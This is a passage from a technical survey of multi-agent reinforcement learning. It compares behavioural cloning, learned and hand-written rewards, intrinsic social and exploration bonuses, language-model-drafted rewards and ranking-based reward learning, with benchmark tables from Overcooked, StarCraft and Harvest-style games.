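The choice of features involves a trade-off. If every state has its own feature, nothing learned in one state carries over to another, and the old coefficient returns. Giving all states the same features makes coverage perfect, but then the features can't describe the task. Useful features keep what affects the decision and drop the rest. The hand-designed features for Carroll and colleagues' cooks, for example, used relative positions. Viano and colleagues also give an algorithm that queries the demonstrators and needs no coverage. A version of it with neural networks clearly outperformed cloning at Tic-Tac-Toe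 and Connect 4.

### What this means for a cooperating team

Most of these theorems concern agents who deviate because they gain from it. If every teammate runs its learned policy, as robots in a closed warehouse might, nobody deviates on purpose, so a clone with a small value gap is a good team even if its regret is large.

People, independently built agents and faulty robots do create situations that the recordings don't contain. Suppose two cooks serve five soups per game, and the second cook brings the dish in every recording. A clone of the first cook has learned to wait for the dish. With the recorded partner, it also serves five soups, so its value gap is zero. With a new partner who never brings the dish, the original cook would have fetched one and served three soups, but the clone keeps waiting and serves none.

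The regret gap doesn't quite capture this loss either. When the agents share a reward, a deviation that benefits one agent benefits them all, so a high regret means that the team is missing an improvement. The loss that matters here is

$$J(\pi_E,\phi)-J(\hat\pi,\phi)$$

which is how much worse the learned team copes with a teammate's behaviour $\phi$ than the demonstrators would. It is the first part of Tang and colleagues' decomposition with its sign reversed. The same gap in the recordings causes both problems, because matching recorded behaviour doesn't limit this difference in either direction.

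The designer can fill the gap by recording the demonstrators with clumsy or unfamiliar partners, or by asking them what they would do. A learned reward can also fill it, but only if the designer has good reason to restrict the reward's form. For example, if the designer knows that the reward depends only on soups served, a cook trained on it with a partner who never brings dishes will learn to fetch the dishes itself. A reward that can take any value in unrecorded states is as arbitrary there as the cloned policy.

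### Cloning against reward learning on benchmarks

Cloning's disadvantage varies by task in published comparisons. An early version of the MIFQ experiments by Bui and colleagues included MAGAIL. The first four rows show the percentage of games won, and the last two show returns.

| Task | Demonstrators | Cloning | MAGAIL | MIFQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, Protoss, 5 against 5 | 87 | 20 | 41 | 63 |
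| StarCraft, Terran, 10 against 10 | 82 | 5 | 1 | 54 |
| StarCraft, Zerg, 10 against 10 | 76 | 5 | 33 | 51 |
| Gold Miner, hard | 70 | 13 | 20 | 25 |
| Covering three landmarks | −10.7 | −23.6 | −30.3 | −23.3 |
| Speaker and listener | −19.7 | −28.6 | −136.5 | −31.3 |

As in the later version, MIFQ did much better than cloning in the battles and little or no better in the simple worlds. MAGAIL beat cloning in three of the first four tasks but did worse in the two simple worlds. Song and colleagues found that MAGAIL beat cloning in similar worlds, but they had started MAGAIL from cloned policies, which may explain much of the difference. Unlike cloning, MAGAIL and MIFQ practised in the simulator, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of learning a reward from the benefit of practice.

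The results are less clear for recordings of real teams. *TacSIm* (Wen, Wang and Wang, 2026) reconstructed player and ball positions from broadcasts of 140 Premier League football matches. It gave five methods the positions at one moment and tested how well they reproduced what followed over 3, 5 or 10 seconds, scoring each on five grids from coarse to very fine. Inverse reinforcement learning beat cloning in 11 of the 15 combinations of grid and duration, often by a small margin. On a 15-by-10 grid, for example, cloning led by 37.9 to 32.5 after 3 seconds but trailed by 8.6 to 11.6 after 10.

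The other three methods beat both in every combination. Two of them are adversarial, and the third, CMIL, copies the players directly but gives them a shared representation of how they coordinate. On the same grid, CMIL scored 43.0 after 3 seconds and 26.4 after 10. For this task, modelling how players depend on each other mattered more than whether a method learned a reward. The benchmark is a rough guide to teamwork, though, because Wen and colleagues score only the path of the ball. They also describe the overall score as a harmonic mean, but their formula and figures use the ordinary average.

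### Clones as training partners

A clone can also stand in for a person while another agent trains. Carroll and colleagues did this in their 2019 Overcooked study. They kept the clone's policy fixed, which made it part of the environment and reduced training to an ordinary single-agent problem. The resulting agent was a better partner than a plain clone.

Every error a clone makes hurts the team when it plays for itself, but its errors are less of a problem when it serves as a training partner, because they give the other agent practice in adapting. However, that agent may adapt to faults that real people don't have. A clone fitted to a few pooled games also behaves like an average player, and there may be no real person who plays that way.

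Later work has addressed these limits in different ways. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* gave simulated partners their own preferences, so the agent trained with a wider range of partners than one clone could provide. Laidlaw and colleagues combined cloning with planning for their Minecraft assistant, and Jha and colleagues varied the training tasks instead of imitating people. Cloned partners remain a simple option when recordings of the intended users exist.

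### Clones as a starting point

A clone can also make a hard task learnable when the designer already has a reward. *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* keeps a frozen clone of each agent in the training loop. At every step, the clone and the learning policy each generate an action for their agent. Value functions that cover the whole team score every combination of these actions, eight for three agents, and the team usually carries out the highest-scoring one. The method also pulls the learning policy towards the clone, but only where the value functions score the clone's action higher. After training, the agents run without the clones or the value functions.

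In the simulated tasks, agents navigate to their goals, thread a ball through a narrow corridor (Buzzwire), lift a package on a beam (Balance), or push a heavy package (Transport). The demonstrators were programs. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Demonstrator | Cloned team | Trained with the clone's help | Trained without demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | −17.9 | −48.7 | −20.9 | −43.9 |
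| Buzzwire | −71.2 | −137.5 | −68.9 | −194.6 |
| Balance, success rate | 37% | 29% | 42% | 0% |
| Transport | 37.2 | 15.7 | 21.3 | −0.05 |

The cloned policies performed worse than their demonstrators on every task. With the reward added, the team outperformed the demonstrator on Buzzwire and Balance. Without demonstrations, the team learned almost nothing on the last three tasks because random play rarely earned a reward.

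In another Buzzwire test, a person recorded 24 episodes, only 13 of which reached the goal. The clone scored −143.4 and the team trained with its help scored −87.7, so even mediocre demonstrations were useful. The researchers suggest that a reward learned from people's preferences could replace the known one, but they have not tested this. One person could then supply both the demonstrations and the goal.

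## Specified and intrinsic rewards as alternatives

A designer who can measure success may not need to learn a reward or copy a policy. They can write the reward directly, add a general-purpose bonus if agents learn too slowly, or have a language model draft and repair the reward. Each option avoids collecting demonstrations, but a team can still learn the wrong behaviour from a reward that looks correct.

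### When a written reward is enough

In a battle game, the simplest reward is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. It is correct and takes one line to write, but a team that starts with random play may never win and so never get any feedback. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this reward on five StarCraft-style maps. Independent PPO won on none of them, and multi-agent PPO won on only one.

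Their own method replaces the reward with a goal, which here is a total enemy health of zero. It also learns from lost battles. A game that ends with enemy health at 40 is a defeat, but it is also an example of how to reduce enemy health to 40. From such examples, two neural networks $\phi$ and $\psi$ learn to score an agent's observation $o$ and action $a$ for any goal $g$:

$$f(o,a,g)=-\lVert\phi(o,a)-\psi(g)\rVert$$

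An action scores high if the goal tends to follow it. Each agent then favours actions that score high for the goal of zero enemy health. This method won games on all five maps. Multi-agent PPO won games on only one of them, where this method won about three times as often.

The win signal therefore defined success well enough, but it was hard to learn from. The goal does add a little information, because it identifies enemy health as the quantity that matters. Nimonkar and colleagues also point out that some tasks are hard to express as a goal. For example, no single state represents serving as many soups as possible or dividing the work fairly.

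### Free-riding, over-harvesting and credit

Rewarding each agent for exactly what it gets can still produce a team that performs badly. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses two games in which five agents each receive a reward of 1 for every apple they collect. In one of them, Cleanup, waste builds up in the water supply, and apples stop growing unless someone removes it. Cleaning brings no reward, so each agent does better by free-riding (staying in the orchard while others clean), but if they all do this, nobody gets any apples.

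In Harvest, agents are tempted to take too many apples. An empty spot regrows an apple with probability 0.05 per step if at least three apples are nearby, 0.005 if there is one, and 0 if there are none. The average wait is 20 steps in the first case and 200 in the second. An agent that strips a patch keeps all the apples, while the whole group bears the loss. Ordinary learners failed to cooperate in either game.

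Giving every agent the group's total reward removes the conflict of interest but makes credit assignment harder, because an agent that does nothing receives the same reward as the others. The total also doesn't reflect how the agents divide the reward. In a four-agent version of Cleanup, *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) reports that one agent trained on the collective reward did most of the cleaning while another monopolised the apples. This may be acceptable if the agents are robots with one owner, but not if they represent different people.

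### Paying agents for social influence

Intrinsic rewards are meant to correct such problems without a new rule for every game. According to *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), reinforcement learning researchers normally use "intrinsic motivation" for any interpretable term added to a reward. The term added in that paper makes agents averse to having a worse reputation than their peers.

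Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, paid agents for affecting what others do. Agent $k$ receives $\alpha e^k+\beta c^k$, where $e^k$ is its task reward and

$$c^k=\sum_{j\neq k}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(p(a^j\mid a^k,s^j)\;\Big\|\;\sum_{\tilde a^k}p(a^j\mid\tilde a^k,s^j)\,p(\tilde a^k\mid s^j)\Big)$$

The first distribution describes what agent $j$ is likely to do given $k$'s actual action. The second averages over the actions $k$ could have taken. Suppose $k$ moves half the time and stands still otherwise, and $j$ goes north 90 per cent of the time when $k$ moves and 10 per cent of the time when it doesn't. On average $j$ goes north half the time, so $k$ receives an influence reward of about 0.37 whether it moves or not. If $j$ ignored $k$, the reward would be zero.

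In both Cleanup and Harvest, groups with the influence reward eventually collected significantly more than ordinary learners. They also did better than agents that could see each other's actions but had no influence reward. In one Cleanup run, an influencing agent learned to move only when it was going for an apple, so its movements signaled that an apple had grown outside a teammate's field of view.

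Influence can also be harmful. A cook who blocks the only doorway greatly affects a partner's behaviour. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge this problem and expect it to be smaller when agents influence each other through messages. A listener trained only on the task reward can ignore useless messages, so a sender has to provide useful information to influence it. In Cleanup, the messages worked best when the senders learned them from the influence reward alone.

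*MAGIC* (2026) finds that influence rewards still mainly capture correlations or immediate responses. A newer version of these rewards that estimates causal effects over one step misses delayed effects and cannot distinguish helpful from harmful influence.

### Paying agents to avoid inequality

Hughes and colleagues adapted inequity aversion, which economists use to explain why people share and punish. At each step, agent $i$ in a group of $N$ receives its own reward $r_i$ minus two penalties:

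$$u_i=r_i-\alpha_i\,\text{behind}_i-\beta_i\,\text{ahead}_i$$

$$\text{behind}_i=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k\neq i}\max(0,\,e_k-e_i),\qquad\text{ahead}_i=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k\neq i}\max(0,\,e_i-e_k)$$

Here $e_i$ is a running total of agent $i$'s recent rewards. At each step it shrinks by the factor $\gamma\lambda$ before the new reward is added, so $\lambda$ sets how fast old rewards fade. The running total is necessary because agents rarely collect apples at the same moment. The weight $\alpha_i$ penalises being behind, which resembles envy, and $\beta_i$ penalises being ahead, which resembles guilt. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=0.05$. If one of two agents has a recent total of 4 and the other has 0, the agent behind loses 20 at that step and the agent ahead loses 0.2.

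Groups of five guilty agents solved Cleanup, with two agents consistently cleaning and the group collecting many apples. Envy did not help there, because punishing free-riders doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but a single envious agent could make the group's harvest sustainable by fining those who took too much. Each fine took 1 reward from the agent imposing it and 50 from its target, so this wasted a lot of reward.

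In both games the penalty worked because it came immediately, long before the damage from free-riding or over-harvesting. When Hughes and colleagues delayed it, the benefit disappeared. Guilty agents were also easy to exploit, so cooperation lasted only if they made up most of the group.

More recent results are mixed. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* reports that inequity-averse agents failed to learn effectively in its version of Cleanup. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) found that inequity-averse agents in Harvest earned less and less as a game went on. Agents with a combined preference for altruism and fairness earned rewards at a nearly constant rate, but they learned more slowly and reached about the same total as the inequity-averse agents at their peak.

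Equality is also a poor measure of cooperation when agents have different opportunities. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner is a repeat offender and gets five extra years whatever happens. If both stay silent, the repeat offender serves six years and the other prisoner one. If the repeat offender defects alone, the sentences are five and three years, which is closer to equal.

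Without inequity aversion, the repeat offender gains one year by defecting. Defecting also narrows the gap from five years to two, so with an envy weight of $\alpha$ the gain rises to $1+3\alpha$, or 16 at $\alpha=5$. The inequality penalty thus encourages defection against a fully cooperating partner.

Demir and colleagues instead measure each agent's running total against its own range:

$$\text{score}_i=\frac{e_i-\text{lowest}_i}{\text{highest}_i-\text{lowest}_i}$$

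On this scale, both prisoners score 0.67 when they stay silent, and a lone defector scores 1 while the partner scores 0. Defecting now gains $0.33-\beta$, so silence is the better choice when the guilt weight $\beta$ is above one third. In asymmetric versions of standard games, agents with the corrected reward learned to cooperate faster than agents using existing methods.

Inequity aversion normally requires agents to see each other's rewards, which they seldom can outside a simulator. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), each agent learned a model of its own reward and applied it to what it saw the others do. This is much simpler than inverse reinforcement learning because it assumes that everyone values the same things. Where that was true, these agents did as well as agents that saw the true rewards in Cleanup and in a game called Escape Room.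 In Harvest, agents that saw the true rewards collected more, but nearly all of the extra went to one agent.

Mohamed and colleagues also found that the most productive settings often left one agent with almost no reward. They then gave each agent a record of everyone's predicted rewards in past games, which reduced the value of further gains for agents that had been ahead. In Escape Room, the agents began to share the job of pulling a lever, which lowers the puller's reward but lets others leave. A designer can also add a social term to a learned reward. Villin and Dimitrakakis inferred each agent's own reward and then set an altruism weight.

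### Shared exploration bonuses

If each agent gets a bonus for reaching states that are new to itself, teammates may search the same places. Iqbal and Sha (2019), in *Coordinated Exploration via Intrinsic Rewards for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore combined the agents' experience. Let $f_j(o_i)$ be how novel agent $i$'s observation would be to agent $j$, for example one divided by the number of times $j$ has seen it, and let $\bar f(o_i)$ be the average over all agents. Two of their bonuses are then

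$$g_i^{\min}=\min_j f_j(o_i),\qquad g_i^{\text{cover}}=\begin{cases}f_i(o_i)&\text{if } f_i(o_i)>\bar f(o_i)\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A third, called burrowing, gives agent $i$ the reward $f_i(o_i)$ only when the observation is less novel to it than to the average agent. Suppose cook A has entered a storeroom once and cook B ten times. The bonus for the next visit is as follows:

| Bonus | Cook A enters | Cook B enters |
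|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 0.1 |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Covering | 1 | 0 |
| Burrowing | 0 | 0.1 |

The minimum bonus sends agents to places that nobody has explored. The covering bonus sends them to places their teammates have seen but they have not, and the burrowing bonus keeps an agent on its own route until it reaches a dead end. The best choice depends on the task. Searchers looking for missing people should spread out, but agents that are safer in a group should stay together. Iqbal and Sha trained policies for all the bonuses at once, and a controller that picked the policies earning the most task reward. In a grid world and the 3D game VizDoom, this matched or beat the best single bonus.

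These bonuses can miss new combinations of familiar states. Two cooks may each have used the same counter hundreds of times but almost never at the same time, when one could hand the other an onion. *Settling Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordinated Exploration by Novelty Sharing* (2024) describes this weakness in its own method, which adds up the agents' individual novelty. *MIR* (2025) rewards each agent for the novelty of what its teammates observe. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) estimates each agent's contribution to the team's exploration by comparing its observation with a counterfactual one. The two later papers report better results in tasks with rare rewards.

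The size of the bonus is also hard to choose. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested a task in which eight agents, four from each side, had to pass through a narrow corridor. A bonus weight of 0.1 worked well, but 0.02 and 1 gave worse results. An agent that explores also changes the environment for its teammates, which can disrupt existing cooperation.

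Son and colleagues therefore maximise exploration on the condition that the team's task reward does not fall below that of a reference policy, such as the previous one. For each action, their method uses the smaller of two numbers:

$$\min\big\{A^{\text{task}}(s,\mathbf{a}),\;S_i^{\text{explore}}(s,\mathbf{a})\big\}$$

Here $A^{\text{task}}$ is the action's estimated advantage for the task and $S_i^{\text{explore}}$ is how far agent $i$'s exploration exceeds a target. If an action has a task advantage of −2, its score cannot exceed −2, however novel the action is. The target changes only after games with a good task score. The method did better than existing ones on three sets of benchmark tasks and doesn't require tuning a bonus weight.

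None of these intrinsic rewards contains information about how people do a task or what they want from it. Unlike potential shaping, they can change which joint policies are equilibria. This matters less over time for novelty counts, because the bonus shrinks as states become familiar, but influence and inequity terms stay in the reward permanently.

### Rewards that language models write and repair

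Language models can write reward functions as code. In a common procedure, the model proposes a reward, a program trains agents on it, and the model revises the code after reading a summary of the results. Urgun and Gungor (2026) argue in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* that such summaries show whether a reward works but not which incentive is wrong.

They show this in an Overcooked layout called Forced Coordination, where a counter separates the two cooks and one has to pass ingredients and dishes to the other. Only a three-onion soup earns the 20 points, but the cooks can start cooking with fewer onions. The game's built-in bonuses give the acting cook 3 points for placing an ingredient, 3 for picking up a useful dish and 5 for picking up a cooked soup. In 150 test games, teams trained with these bonuses delivered 407 soups. None earned the 20 points, and 386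 contained a single onion. Each of those 386 still earned at least 8 bonus points, 3 for the onion and 5 for the soup.

Urgun and Gungor gave the language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, a diagnostic that finds such errors. It takes a recorded state and runs the simulator twice, once with agent $i$ interacting with the object in front of it and once with the agent standing still. It then computes

$$d_i=r_i(\text{interact})-r_i(\text{stay})$$

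under the candidate reward. For picking up a worthless soup, the built-in bonuses gave $d_i=+5$ when it should have been negative. The model edits the code, tries it in short training runs and submits it for full training. Only the task score decides which reward wins.

When the model penalised both starting an invalid soup and picking one up, the cooks stopped making those mistakes but served nothing. When it added credit shared by both cooks for placing ingredients and a small penalty for holding a dish too early, the score in a trial run rose to 110.7. The final version, which also rewarded the supplier when the other cook collected a valid soup, scored 128.7.

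Urgun and Gungor then trained new teams on each type of reward. In Asymmetric Advantages, the cooks have separate kitchens with two shared pots. In Level-Based Foraging, two agents have to pick up each food item together, and the maximum score is 1.

| Reward | Forced Coordination | Asymmetric Advantages | Level-Based Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.704 |
| Hand-written bonuses, shared in Overcooked | 65.6 | 194.8 | 0.664 |
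| Language model with training summaries | 65.1 | 345.3 | 0.742 |
| Language model with tools | 37.3 | 372.1 | 0.747 |
| Language model with tools and diagnostic | 87.2 | 380.4 | 0.882 |

The model with the diagnostic had the highest average on every task, but each average covers only five training runs. In Forced Coordination, the 95 per cent interval for its lead over the hand-written bonuses ran from −8.8 to 50.3. After twice as much training, the intervals for its lead over all three alternatives included zero. The diagnostic may therefore have made learning faster without improving the final team much. It also required a person to decide beforehand which events count as mistakes.

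The evidence about credit is stronger. Urgun and Gungor kept the team's total bonus the same and changed only who received it. With the hand-written bonuses, the score was 65.6 when the cooks shared them and 0.4 when only the cook who acted received them. In the repaired reward, placing an ingredient gave 4.5 points to the cook who placed it and 1.5 to the supplier. Giving all 6 points to the cook who placed it reduced the score by 67.7, also to 0.4, because the supplier mostly stopped passing ingredients.

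This effect occurs only if each agent learns from its own reward. A designer who trains agents on individually fitted rewards, such as those from MA-AIRL, should check for the same problem, because those rewards may credit only the agent that completes a joint action.

### Learning a reward from ranked team behaviour

Sometimes a designer can judge a whole game but can't say how much each step contributed. Preference-based inverse reinforcement learning fits a reward to a ranking of recorded games, so that higher-ranked games have higher total rewards. The players don't have to be experts. Bui and colleagues used a form of this in MisoDICE, but only to sort recordings before imitation.

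In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) trained new teams on such a reward. Their main environment is a simplified Harvest game with two agents on an eight-by-eight grid and a central tree with 16 apples. Apples regrow faster when more remain. They recorded 500 games of random play, each 1,000 steps long, and removed some apples halfway through each game.

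They ranked the games by how well the group coped with the loss. The ranking used four indicators: each agent's consumption, the number of apples left, the inequality of consumption, and a hunger index based on how long agents went between apples. For each indicator $k$, they compared the disrupted game with an undisrupted one:

$$\rho_k=\frac{t_d+F_k\,\Delta t_f+R_k\,\Delta t_r}{t_d+\Delta t_f+\Delta t_r}$$

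The disruption occurs at time $t_d$, after which the indicator gets worse for $\Delta t_f$ steps and then recovers for $\Delta t_r$ steps. $F_k$ and $R_k$ are the average ratios of disrupted to undisrupted performance in those two periods. The paper prints them as integrals, which would count the length of each period twice. If apples disappear at step 500 and performance then averages half its normal level for 100 steps and three quarters for the next 400, the score is $(500+50+300)/1000=0.85$.

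The overall resilience score $\rho$ is the harmonic mean of the separate scores, which gives extra weight to the worst one. Four scores of 1 and one of 0.2 have an ordinary average of 0.84 but a harmonic mean of 0.56. A group therefore can't make up for starving one agent by doing well on everything else.

#### Turning the ranking into a reward

Let $G(\tau)$ be the total learned reward over game $\tau$. For each pair in which game $\tau_i$ ranks above game $\tau_j$, the margin loss is

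$$\max\big(0,\;\delta_{ij}-(G(\tau_i)-G(\tau_j))\big)$$

The margin $\delta_{ij}$ is either 1 for every pair or the difference between the two resilience scores. The probabilistic loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{G(\tau_i)}}{e^{G(\tau_i)}+e^{G(\tau_j)}}$$

If the better game has a total of 5.0 and the worse one 4.6, the margin loss with $\delta_{ij}=1$ is 0.6 and the probabilistic loss is about 0.51. If the totals are 7 and 4, the margin loss is zero, but the probabilistic loss is about 0.05 and still pushes the totals apart.

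Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues used the margin loss with two margins and three ways of sampling pairs, and the probabilistic loss with the same three sampling methods, for a total of nine variants. They fitted each variant with three kinds of reward function, giving 27 configurations. The first kind was a weighted sum of six hand-designed features: the number of apples left, each agent's distance to the nearest apple, the difference between those distances, and the density of apples around each agent. The second was a weighted sum of the raw state variables, and the third was a neural network.

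They tested the learned rewards alone and in a hybrid that also gave each agent its individual reward for eating apples. Several rewards fitted with the probabilistic loss produced very resilient groups that ate little. The researchers therefore looked for a configuration that combined high resilience, high total reward, few games in which an agent ate the last apple, and little variation between games. They chose a hybrid with the margin loss and the hand-designed features. They suggest that 500 games were too few for the raw state and the neural network.

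#### Results

The main test used 500 new games of up to 5,000 steps with three disruptions. Some apples disappeared at step 1,250, regrowth slowed for a time from step 2,500, and one agent moved at random from step 3,750 to 3,900. The comparison teams played at random, used PPO with 1 point per apple, or used QMIX with 10 points per apple. QMIX was given the larger reward because its agents had drifted away from the apples when they received only 1 point for each.

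With the hybrid reward, an agent ate the last apple in 13.2 per cent of games, far less often than with random play, PPO or QMIX. The hybrid team also ate significantly more apples than all three and made the resource last significantly longer. Its resilience was significantly higher than that of the random and PPO teams, but not significantly higher than that of the QMIX team.

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues also ran a larger test, with four agents and three trees on a 16-by-16 grid. They kept the winning procedure and fitted a new reward to 400 games of random play. They didn't run QMIX in this test. Each team played 50 games of up to 2,000 steps.

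| Team | Resilience | Apples eaten | Length in steps | Games in which an agent ate the last apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid reward | 0.889 | 22.93 | 1,923 | 6 of 50 |
| PPO, 1 point per apple | 0.814 | 16.74 | 1,450 | 25 of 50 |
| Random play | 0.274 | 14.51 | 760 | 50 of 50 |

The hybrid team again ate significantly more and lasted significantly longer than the PPO team. The difference in resilience was not significant, even though the ranking measured resilience.

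#### How much the learning contributed

The results show that a team can learn to conserve a resource from recordings of players who had no such aim. Applying ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to random play would have revealed no preferences. The information about which outcomes are good came from the resilience score, which the researchers designed by hand. The method is therefore closer to writing a reward than to learning one from demonstrators. The designer specifies how to score a whole game, and fitting the reward function turns that score into feedback for every step.

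It is unclear whether the fit was necessary, because Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues did not train a team directly on the resilience score or set the weights of the six features by hand. A small bonus for every apple left on the tree might have worked just as well. They argue that the features alone don't guarantee good policies, which is plausible, but only a comparison with hand-set weights could show how much the ranking added. Kurzer and colleagues did include a hand-tuned reward when they tested learned rewards for driving.

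The PPO team was also a weak baseline, because its agents had only individual rewards, which lead to over-harvesting in this game. The hybrid gave its agents a common interest as well, so some of its advantage may have come simply from sharing a reward. Inequity aversion, which Hughes and colleagues had already used in a similar game, would have been a more informative comparison.

Selection is also a concern in the two-agent test, because the researchers chose the winning configuration from many partly for its low rate of last-apple games and high total reward, then reported that it did well on similar measures. The new disruptions reduce this concern, and the four-agent test avoids most of it because the researchers reused the procedure without another search. The drop from 25 to 6 last-apple games is therefore the best evidence that the approach works beyond the original grid.

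The ranking also requires information that many designers lack: the full state, the time of the disruption and a comparable game without a disruption. But the winning reward is easy to inspect. It has positive weights for being close to apples and having many nearby, and a negative weight for one agent being much closer to apples than the other. These weights are consistent with the behaviour of the two-agent team, in which one agent roamed while the other stayed near the right-hand edge.

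### Choosing between the approaches

A team of agents can combine these approaches by starting from cloned policies, training on a written task score and using an exploration bonus until it begins to succeed. The table shows how each condition affects the choice.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Are good demonstrations available? | Clone them first. Learn a reward if the clone is not good enough or has to work elsewhere. | Write a reward, or rank whatever recordings exist and learn from the ranking. |
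| Is success easy to measure? | Train on that measure. If success is rare, add demonstrations, potential shaping or an exploration bonus. Check each agent's incentives as well as the team's total. | Learn the reward from demonstrations or rankings, or copy the policy. |
| Is a simulator available? | Any of the approaches is possible, and the designer can test a reward by training new teams on it. | Clone the policy, or fit a reward with a method that needs only recordings. Training a new team on that reward then means practising in the real environment. |
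| Will the setting or the partners change? | Prefer a written reward if one exists. Otherwise learn one from several settings and partners, since cloning's guarantees depend on what the recordings cover. | A clone may be enough. |
| Must people be able to inspect the reward? | Use readable code or a weighted sum of a few named features, and test what agents do with it. | A neural network is an option if there is enough data to fit and test it. |
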